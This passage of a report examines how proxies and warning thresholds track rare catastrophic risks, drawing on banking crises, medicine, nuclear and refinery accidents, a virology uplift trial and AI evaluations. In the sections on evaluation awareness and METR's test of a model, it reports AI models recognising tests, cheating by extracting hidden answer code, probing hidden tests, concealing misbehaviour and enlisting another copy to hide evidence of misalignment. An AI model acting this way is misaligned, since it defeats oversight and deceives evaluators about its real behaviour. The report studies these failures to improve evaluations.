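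The danger level is also uncertain. If the true level is half of what the developer assumed, an alert set at 55% of the assumed level goes off only after the model has become dangerous. To cover that error, the developer would have to halve the alert level to about 28%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it. In one of its examples, a model reaches the threshold when it writes damaging, self-spreading attack code in 10% of attempts. An alert at 55% of that level would be a success rate of 5.5%. In 20 attempts, testers would expect about one success at the alert level and two at the danger level, which is too small a difference to tell the two levels apart. They would need hundreds of attempts, or a related task on which the model succeeds more often.

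Experts can disagree for good reasons about what threshold should trigger action, but *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* says they must settle the disagreement when they design the test. A company that has already seen an unwelcome result has a strong incentive to conclude that the threshold was too strict.

### When the numbers are guesses

Both the base rate and the costs are hard to estimate for events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on such estimates when the event is human extinction. AI forecasters have no past cases like those insurers use for drivers, and no theory like the physics astronomers use to estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider their estimates to be guesses expressed as numbers.

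Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%, after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Past accuracy can't show whom to believe, because someone can forecast everyday events well and still exaggerate the chance of very rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take around 100 million forecasts to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is otherwise perfect but never gives a probability below 1%. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths so far to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

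Defenders of explicit estimates reply that regulators can't avoid making these judgements. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If his threshold were 5%, he would be treating it as 19 times as bad. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about AI companies, which already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model. If a company states its assumptions, others can challenge them. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific risk. Outsiders can therefore challenge how OpenAI defines severe harm, but not how likely it thinks that harm is or what probability it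 would accept.

The defenders are right that every cut-off implies something about how likely danger is and how bad each kind of error would be, but a cut-off on a test score reveals only the two in combination. For example, a regulator who sets the cut-off at S = 2 could think that 1% of systems are dangerous and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, or that 10% are dangerous and a miss is 4.5 times as bad. Two officials could therefore agree on the cut-off while disagreeing about both assumptions, and nobody would know unless they wrote their assumptions down.

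A written guess can still be inaccurate. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. This works for events that happen often enough to check, such as a model reaching a given test score. Narayanan and Kapoor also support such forecasts, so they and Hickman disagree about forecasting rare catastrophes.

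How much a wrong guess matters depends on the response. The test from the start of this section catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table applies it to three responses, for which a miss is 100, 10 and 2 times as bad as a false alarm. Their triggers are about 1%, 9% and 33%, respectively.

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged system is dangerous | Cheap response (1%) | Moderate response (9%) | Drastic response (33%) |
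|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | Yes | No | No |
| 1% | 15% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10% | 67% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

More testing is justified for flagged systems at all three base rates, although they differ by a factor of 100, so a regulator could require it without settling who is right about the danger. The drastic response is justified at a base rate of 10% but not at 1%, so that decision depends on knowing the base rate. At 10%, even a system that passes the test has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. That is just enough to justify more testing, so the test result no longer affects whether to require it.

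This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But if the danger is real and only a drastic response would prevent it, a government that takes only modest steps will learn more about the danger without stopping it.

The cost rule is least helpful when a miss could mean extinction. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger falls to 0.0001%. At all three base rates in the table, even systems that pass the test would be well above that level, so following the rule would mean acting against every system. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else.

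Before accepting such an answer, a regulator should check how much harm a false alarm might do, because a drastic response can also be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, F could be enormous too, and the trigger would no longer be close to zero. One of their readers objected that if risk estimates are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, they can't be confident about this claim either.

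## Checking that a proxy tracks the danger

Even a carefully set trigger is no help if the proxy doesn't move with the danger. Researchers call the check for this *validation*. The simplest method is to compare past readings of the proxy with what happened next, and count the hits, misses and false alarms. This requires past events, which researchers don't have for engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI. Banking crises are much more common, so economists have thoroughly tested a warning sign for them.

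### A warning sign with a track record

Banking crises often follow periods of unusually heavy borrowing. Economists measure this with the *credit gap*, which is the ratio of household and company debt to a country's yearly output (GDP), minus the long-term trend of that ratio. If private debt is 160% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 10 percentage points. Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank safety, regulators use the gap as a guide to when banks should build extra capital to absorb losses. The suggested buildup starts when the gap exceeds 2 points and reaches its maximum at 10.

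Drehmann (2013), in *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, tested the gap on 39 economies that had 33 crises, using data from as early as 1970. He counted a warning whenever the gap exceeded a chosen threshold, and called it correct if a crisis began within three years. The false-alarm rates below follow from the noise-to-signal ratios he reports.

| Gap that triggers a warning | Crises predicted | Calm periods with a false alarm |
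|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 91% | 44% |
| 4 points | 85% | 35% |
| 6 points | 82% | 27% |
| 8 points | 79% | 21% |
| 10 points | 70% | 15% |

Because a country has a crisis only about once every 20 to 25 years, even a warning at the highest threshold would be wrong more often than right. Some of the false alarms are debatable, though. Britain's warnings counted as false because they came too early, four or more years before a crisis. Germany's gap was high around 2000 and no crisis followed, but its banks came under enough stress to justify extra capital.

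Drehmann could also use past crises to choose between two versions of the proxy, one counting only lending by domestic banks and the other counting credit from all sources. At a threshold of 10 points, the bank version predicted 48% of crises and the broader version 70%. Before the 2008 crisis, much of Britain's credit boom came from other lenders, so the bank version missed it. Both versions had seemed reasonable, so without past crises to compare them against, a designer would have had to guess.

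Economists use the curve of hits against false alarms described in the previous section to compare indicators without fixing a threshold. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, explain that the area under this curve summarises how well an indicator separates crises from calm. The area equals the chance that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen quarter before a crisis than in a randomly chosen calm quarter. An indicator no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

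*Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?* (Drehmann and Yetman, 2021) gives the credit gap a score of about 0.8, based on data from 41 economies and 27 crises. About 30% of its signals were wrong, so a regulator who followed it mechanically for ten years could expect to be misled for about three of those years.

Drehmann and Yetman calculated each reading using only data up to that date, because that is all a regulator would have had. One version of the gap in the academic literature, which measures credit per person and estimates each country's trend separately, seemed to predict crises well when calculated with the full history. When Drehmann and Yetman recalculated it this way, its score fell by an average of 0.26, and it did no better than chance.

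### What the critics found

The economist James Hamilton argued in 2018 that the usual way of estimating the trend creates patterns that aren't in the data, and that nobody should use it. Drehmann and Yetman accept the criticism but think the choice should depend on which measure gives the best warnings. Hamilton's alternative did slightly better when they estimated it for all countries together. A regulator who switched to it could expect the right signal in one more quarter over ten years.

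Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, found that revisions to the US credit-to-GDP gap were as large as the gap itself, mostly because new data changed the estimated trend. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that a gap calculated with hindsight predicts crises no better than the original reading, except when the crisis is less than a year away. The gap may therefore be a useful warning of crises even if it measures excess credit poorly.

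The evidence is weaker for emerging economies, where Drehmann and Tsatsaronis had at most ten crises to study. In these countries, the gap was only marginally better than chance at predicting crises more than three years ahead. Much of the supporting research also comes from the Bank for International Settlements, whose economists proposed the indicator. Even so, few warning signs for rare disasters have been tested so thoroughly, and this one still gives wrong signals about 30% of the time. Designers of AI proxies, who have no catastrophes to test against, have little reason to expect their proxies to do better.

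### The prosecutor's fallacy

The credit-gap studies compared crises with calm periods, but many searches for warning signs cover only disasters. Suppose an engineer examines ten collapsed bridges and finds rust on nine. If nine in ten standing bridges are also rusty, rust doesn't help predict which will fall next.

It is a mistake to treat the share of collapses that had a warning sign as the chance that a warning sign means a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this mistake to an error in a California court case from the 1960s. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching a victim's description of the offender, and a lower court convicted a defendant who matched. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968, because several people in a city of millions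 might match. The testimony gave the chance that an innocent person would match, but the court needed the chance that a person who matched was innocent.

Boettiger and Hastings were interested in ecosystems that change suddenly, such as a lake that fills with algae. In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Its fluctuations then grow larger (rising variance), and each reading looks more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation). Researchers had looked for these signs in historical records of systems known to have collapsed.

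To test this practice, Boettiger and Hastings simulated 1,000 animal populations under constant conditions. No population was approaching a tipping point, but any that fell below a certain size by chance would die out, and 266 did. Many of these showed much stronger rises in variance and autocorrelation before the collapse than otherwise identical populations that survived. A researcher who examined only the collapsed populations could have wrongly concluded that these rises were signs of worsening conditions.

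The bias arises because a stable population usually recovers from a bad year. To collapse by chance, it needs a run of bad years, and such a run raises both measures. These warnings shouldn't count as successes, even though the populations died out, because each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse at the time of the warning. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, in which researchers record which copies survive as well as which collapse.

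In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed temperatures from ten honeybee hives in northern Italy. Five hives had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. In the infested hives, variance and autocorrelation often rose, as the theory of critical slowing down predicts.

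Variance and autocorrelation also rose in many healthy hives. Their area-under-the-curve scores were 0.32 and 0.48 with daily data, and 0.53 and 0.38 with readings taken every 20 minutes. A simple fall in average temperature did somewhat better, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise estimates, but an analyst with data from only the five collapsed hives would have seen a promising signal and could not have discovered that it was nearly useless.

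Proverbio and colleagues separate three requirements that are easy to confuse. The system must produce the signal, the available measurements must be good enough to detect it, and the signal must distinguish cases that end badly from those that don't. The hives met the first requirement, at least in mathematical models. But in simulations with a year of data, no lasting signal reached statistical significance. Reaching it would have taken about 1,600 days of readings, far longer than a beekeeper has to save a colony.

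AI investigators may also be tempted to study only the failures. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the message board in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack. An investigator might find that most of the 700 had first complained that their task was impossible, and propose such complaints as a warning sign. Before adopting that sign, a developer would need to know how many of the other 500 had also complained, and how often agents complain in ordinary work.

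### When improving the proxy causes harm

A proxy can predict harm reliably and still mislead someone who acts on it. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that belief.

The researchers enrolled only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the main comparison in 1991, in which 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients in the drug group had died (8.3%), compared with 26 in the placebo group (3.5%). The drugs should have prevented deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular heart rhythms, but there were 43 in the drug group and 16 in the placebo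 group. The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, but had to stop that study too. In its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

The extra beats predicted death, but they may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the damage, and they could also cause deadly rhythms. Suppose patients with many extra beats have a 6% chance of dying and those with few have a 3% chance. A doctor might expect a drug that suppresses the beats to halve the risk. But if the drug itself adds five percentage points, a patient whose extra beats are suppressed would have an 8% chance of dying if the suppression helps as much as expected, and an 11% chance if it doesn't help at all.

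In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid substitute outcome requires. It must predict the real outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's entire effect on that outcome. In other words, once a doctor knows a patient's reading on the proxy, knowing whether the patient took the drug should not change the estimated risk:

chance of death, given the proxy and the treatment = chance of death, given the proxy alone

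The count of extra beats failed this condition because the heart drugs affected survival in ways the count did not measure. Very few proxies meet the condition exactly, so in practice researchers look for several trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome, and check whether treatments that improved the proxy more also saved more lives. A relationship found this way may hold only for similar treatments, because a new drug can have a new side effect.

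The same problem can affect AI safeguards. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about experiments with viruses, and the model's score on a virology test falls by half. A determined user might still get nearly as much help by asking a series of harmless-looking questions. Before treating the lower score as proof of lower risk, the developer would have to show that the training also reduces what people can do with the model.

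### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The best-documented check of an AI proxy concerns whether models that know a lot about viruses make novices more capable in the laboratory. The proxy is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners published in 2025. Test-takers read about practical problems in virology experiments and select all the correct statements from a list. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts. According to TIME, California's 2025 report on AI policy included the 94% result and cited evidence that AI was close to letting novices create biological threats.

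But the test doesn't involve novices, and nobody handles a virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and does not measure whether someone could carry out a biological attack from start to finish. Developers also don't always use the whole test. Of the 279 questions, Beam's developer left out the 172 that require images, although laboratory workers often have to judge a problem by looking at it.

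Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. After everyone had received four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3 and had no filters against misuse.

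Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and worked on five tasks. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

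Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. The group with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

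Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate handicap and a substantial benefit. They put the chance that AI helped at least somewhat at about 85%. The gains on individual tasks do not simply multiply, and the same model estimated that AI made a novice about 1.3 times as likely to complete the whole core sequence, again with a wide interval. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose it after the trial had ended.

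### Why the two results can both be right

The test and the trial measured different things, as the table shows.

| | Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs the task | A model working alone | A novice, with or without a model |
| Comparison | Expert virologists | Novices with the internet |
| Task | Written questions about experiments | Eight weeks of laboratory work |
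| Result | o3 about 44%, experts about 22% | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

On the test, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical language. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know which details matter, what to ask next or whether the model's answer is wrong. The models in the trial often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than participants without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

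Laboratory work also requires physical skill. If a beginner's poor manual technique ruins 70% of attempts at a procedure, even perfect advice can't raise the success rate above 30%. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see the techniques as well as read about them. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to a model. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

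A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, helps separate these explanations because its participants worked entirely on computers. It recruited 10 people without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one, and gave them several sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. However, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the participants were not getting all the help the models could give.

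AI seems to have helped novices much more with on-screen questions than with laboratory work. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks, but it suggests that the virology test is a reasonable proxy for the quality of a model's advice and a poor one for how much that advice helps a beginner in a laboratory.

This matters for the expert survey described at the start of the report. The median expert in that survey estimated that the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic would be five times higher if a model matched top virologists on this test. The trial doesn't refute that estimate, which also had to allow for skilled attackers and for more people deciding to try. But it gives those experts a reason to ask how much of the increase depended on novices gaining laboratory skills.

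### What the trial can't rule out

The trial's main result leaves open whether AI made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to complete the core tasks. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Detecting smaller effects would require a much larger trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with a standard statistical test. Detecting a rise to 1.4 times that rate would take about 1,600 in each group. Recording progress through the intermediate steps costs less than enlarging the trial. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with AI completed 21 of them. People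 who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually, but the trial was too short to test this.

The trial's models are also out of date. Participants had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the final weeks, and to nothing released after August 2025. Hong and colleagues mention that newer biology tools make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the weaknesses they observed. No public laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been completed by November 2026. Regulators therefore have to rely on results from older models to estimate what current test scores mean for novices.

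Skilled users might benefit more than beginners. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer, ask a more precise question and carry out the advice. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so it provides no direct evidence about them. Among participants given AI, heavier users did no better at growing cells, so using a model more did not make up for a lack of skill.

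The laboratory differed from an attacker's situation in other ways. The researchers made success easier by supplying the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and by simplifying the DNA assembly. But participants worked alone on a fixed schedule and could not study the tasks at home, while an attacker might have helpers and more than eight weeks. The completion rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many attackers would succeed, with or without AI.

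### Checks for harms that have never happened

Even without past catastrophes to study, a designer can test parts of the chain that links a proxy to the harm. The easiest check is *expert review*, in which people who did not design the proxy search the threat model for steps the proxy does not cover. Expert review can reveal obvious mistakes, but experts often share the same assumptions. In a survey that accompanied the laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the trial did not find the large benefit they expected from AI.

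A designer can also check whether different proxies for the same danger agree, since they should usually rise and fall together. In the bee study, hive temperature sometimes stayed stable while the colony shrank, which was a reason to doubt temperature as a proxy even before any hive collapsed. Agreement is more convincing when the proxies have different weaknesses. Two written virology tests may agree because textbook knowledge raises scores on both, so a written test and a practical exercise make a better pair.

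Proxies are also harder to check in AI because newer models tend to do better at almost everything. Scores in virology and chess would probably rise together across several generations of models, although neither measures the other. Comparing models of similar general ability is more informative. If the models that do unusually well on a virology test also give novices unusually good help, the test is measuring something specific to biology.

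*Realistic trials* provide stronger evidence because researchers can observe people or systems attempting a harmless version of the dangerous task. They can also create cases where they already know the right answer. Airport authorities do this when they send staff through security with imitation weapons, and researchers did something similar when they ran redesigned proteins of concern through DNA screening software. An AI developer could train one copy of a model in a harmless but difficult laboratory skill, leave another copy without that training, and check whether evaluators can tell them apart. If they can't, a low score on their test is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

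The last check is *comparison with near misses*, the events closest to the harm. A useful proxy should have produced a warning before the near misses but not in most similar cases where nothing went wrong. In the UK AI Security Institute's review of 122 test runs, for example, agents took unsanctioned action in 10. Suppose a monitor had flagged 8 of those 10 runs and 11 of the other 112. It would have caught 80% of the incidents with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. But with only ten incidents, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%.

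Studying only near misses can also mislead an analyst. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the prosecutor's fallacy argument to any unusually large fluctuation, including one from which the system recovers. A proxy that predicts small incidents may not predict a catastrophe with a different cause. For example, a monitor that detects agents cheating on impossible tasks might miss a capable system that waits until nobody is watching.

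The number of these checks a proxy needs depends on its use. Expert review and some agreement with other measures may be enough for a filter that only selects models for further testing, if someone regularly examines a sample of the models it does not select. A regulator who relies on a test score to permit the release of a powerful model also needs evidence from realistic trials, and should have those trials repeated when the models or their users become more capable.

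## How a working proxy stops tracking the danger

A proxy can pass every check and still fail later, because the checks took place before anyone had a reason to change the reading. Once a licence or a release date depends on a number, people try to improve the number, and the easiest way to do that often doesn't reduce the danger. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

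Goodhart's law takes its name from this remark. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who found at least four mechanisms behind it. An overseer would notice different things in each case.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selecting on noise. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all of which give a dangerous answer to 10% of harmful requests, and tests each version on 50 requests. About 90% of the time, at least one version will by luck give two dangerous answers or fewer, a measured rate of 4% or less. If the developer releases that version with its test result, the reported rate will be less than half the true one. An overseer who repeated the test with new requests would measure a rate of about 10%.

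*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of the problem to overcome, because Bayes' theorem can correct for it. If half the variation between versions' scores is noise, a version that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average.

Pressure can also push a proxy outside the range in which anyone checked it, which is called *extremal* Goodhart. Among laboratories that report between two and ten accidents a year, those with fewer reports may well be more careful. But if a busy laboratory reports none in ten years, its staff may not recognise accidents or may be afraid to report them. An overseer might still treat that laboratory as a model for others, because its record is better than any in the data that justified the proxy.

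Whether this kind of pressure is useless or harmful depends on how far the measure can depart from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the worst results come when the gap between the two is occasionally enormous. If most laboratories leave out an accident or two and a few hide dozens, a regulator who rewards the lowest counts will increasingly reward the laboratories that hide the most. In the weak form of the law, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it, more pressure on the measure doesn't advance the goal, so the laboratories become no safer. In the strong form, more pressure does damage, for example because an infected worker doesn't report the accident and exposes his family.

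*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a proxy that doesn't cause the harm. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that changing such a proxy may not affect the goal. The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats without saving lives are a medical example. Suppose AI agents often complain that a task is impossible before they cheat on it. If a developer trained them to stop complaining, the impossible tasks and the cheating would remain, and the developer would have lost a warning sign. An overseer would see the proxy improve while the number of near misses stayed the same.

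In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone games the measure on purpose, as when an attacker redesigns a protein to get past DNA screening. Gaming often leaves a cluster of readings just below the limit. Orders of 45 to 49 nucleotides, for example, fall just short of the minimum length for screening under the new US policy. If they rose from 2% to 10% of a supplier's business after the policy took effect, some customers would probably be splitting their orders. Most of them might only want to avoid a delay, but the supplier couldn't easily tell which ones had something to hide.

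### When a model recognises the test

An AI system can defeat a measure without being told to, for example through *evaluation awareness*, its recognition that it is in a test. Researchers can look for signs of this in models' written reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied an OpenAI training run in which such signs reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6%. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two rises are hard to compare because different tests can give very different rates. The rates are also minimums, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

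Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly whether records of conversations and longer tasks came from tests or ordinary use. They used 413 records from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether the exchange was meant to accomplish something practical or to measure performance. The models' area-under-the-curve scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

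These scores measure what models can do when asked, which is probably more than they do unprompted. The records of ordinary use came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's real traffic. Every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a different mix of records would have changed the scores.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed the internal signals linked to test awareness and the model's safety-related behaviour changed too.

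Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, meaning they would misbehave in real use. Safe models always pass a behavioural test. Dangerous models pass 20% of the time if they don't recognise the test, and every time if they do. If dangerous models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If they recognise it 80% of the time, the chance after a pass is about 8.5%. If they always recognise it, the chance stays at 10%, so the developer learns nothing from a pass. Bad behaviour in a test is still more informative than a pass, though a model that recognises a simulation might also misbehave because it expects no real consequences.

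An overseer can't detect this failure from the scores, which would look excellent. METR (2026) faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and in incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was partly reassured that these faults were caught, because a developer that catches them would probably catch worse ones. It would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

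A fall in observed faults can therefore mean that training worked or that monitoring stopped working. METR approves of OpenAI's choice not to train the model against its written reasoning, because such training would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. The drawback is that OpenAI has to leave unwelcome reasoning in place, even though it could easily train the model to stop writing it.

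### A test with no room at the top

METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. It also submitted trial answers containing code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

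| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

If GPT-5.6 could complete tasks that take a person 11.3 hours, it would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the figure were 270 hours, it would be completing tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

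In the earlier example, a regulator sets the danger level at 40 hours and the alert at 22. The lowest estimate falls below the alert, while the other two are far above the danger level, so the regulator's response would depend on how cheating is scored. No scoring convention is obviously correct, because a model that cheats may be unable to solve the task honestly, or cheating may have been easier. For a regulator worried about hacking, the cheating itself could be a sign of the dangerous skill.

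Even without cheating, the test would have measured a much stronger model poorly. A test is *saturated* when the best models score close to the maximum. Suppose 95 of a test's 100 tasks take a person less than ten hours. A model that can do only those tasks would score 95, and a model that can also do hundred-hour tasks could score at most 100. Chance could account for several of those five points. Progress would appear to slow down just as the test stopped measuring it. An alert based on this test would already have gone off, so it couldn't warn of the next danger.

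METR relied instead on other evidence, mainly benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement seems reasonable, but a trend is least useful for detecting a sudden departure from it, which is when a warning matters most.

### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

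Overseers in older industries have also trusted good readings for too long. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped. Next to it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin stainless-steel lining that held the reactor's pressure even though it wasn't designed to.

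The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had considered Davis-Besse a good performer. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* explains how the official indicators missed the problem. From April 2000, the NRC rated plants partly on figures that their operators reported. The indicator for coolant leaks stayed Green, the best rating, as long as leakage was no more than half the permitted limit. At Davis-Besse, that meant 0.5 gallons a minute from unidentified sources, and the plant did not exceed it while the system was in place. Leakage had reached 0.8 gallons a minute in 1999, which would have triggered an extra inspection if the indicator had existed then.

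The reading may have been accurate, but the threshold was wrong for this danger. Tests had indicated that the acid could remove about four inches of steel a year at leak rates too small for existing detection systems to measure directly, so severe corrosion could occur under a Green rating. Some NRC staff knew of these test results, but most did not.

There were other signs. In 1999 the filters on the plant's radiation monitors clogged so often that staff planned to replace them every other day, and a laboratory found iron oxide in them, which meant steel was corroding somewhere. In 2000 workers photographed red-brown deposits on the reactor lid. An NRC inspector based at the plant knew about deposits on the lid but did not investigate them or tell his supervisor. Leaks and deposits were a recurring nuisance in the industry, so each sign was easy to explain away on its own. The NRC task force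 thought the iron oxide should have changed how the agency saw the leak.

The plant's good reputation made it less likely that anyone would put the signs together. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed the leakage, but only two items from them reached the NRC's running record of the plant, and both showed the operator in a good light. At review meetings, staff spent much less time on plants they thought were doing well. The NRC had an inspection procedure for acid corrosion, but it was optional, and inspectors had used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. In September 2001, less than six months before workers found the cavity, the agency cancelled the procedure for lack of use.

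### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm failed to go off. The liquid overflowed and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), found that managers had also been relying on a misleading measure.

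BP judged safety mainly by its rate of personal injuries, which was very low at Texas City. Most such injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Explosions have other causes, such as corroded pipes, broken instruments and poor procedures, and preventing them is a separate discipline called *process safety*. The CSB called the injury rate a "misleading indicator" of process safety. BP also tied incentives to injury measures, which gave managers a reason to concentrate on them.

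The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's US refineries and concluded that reliance on injury data had helped create "a false sense of confidence" about process safety. The panel accepted that BP had significantly improved personal safety. The injury rate was a valid measure of personal safety, but BP had also used it to judge process safety. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it took a low rate of harmful chatbot answers as evidence that its agents were under control.

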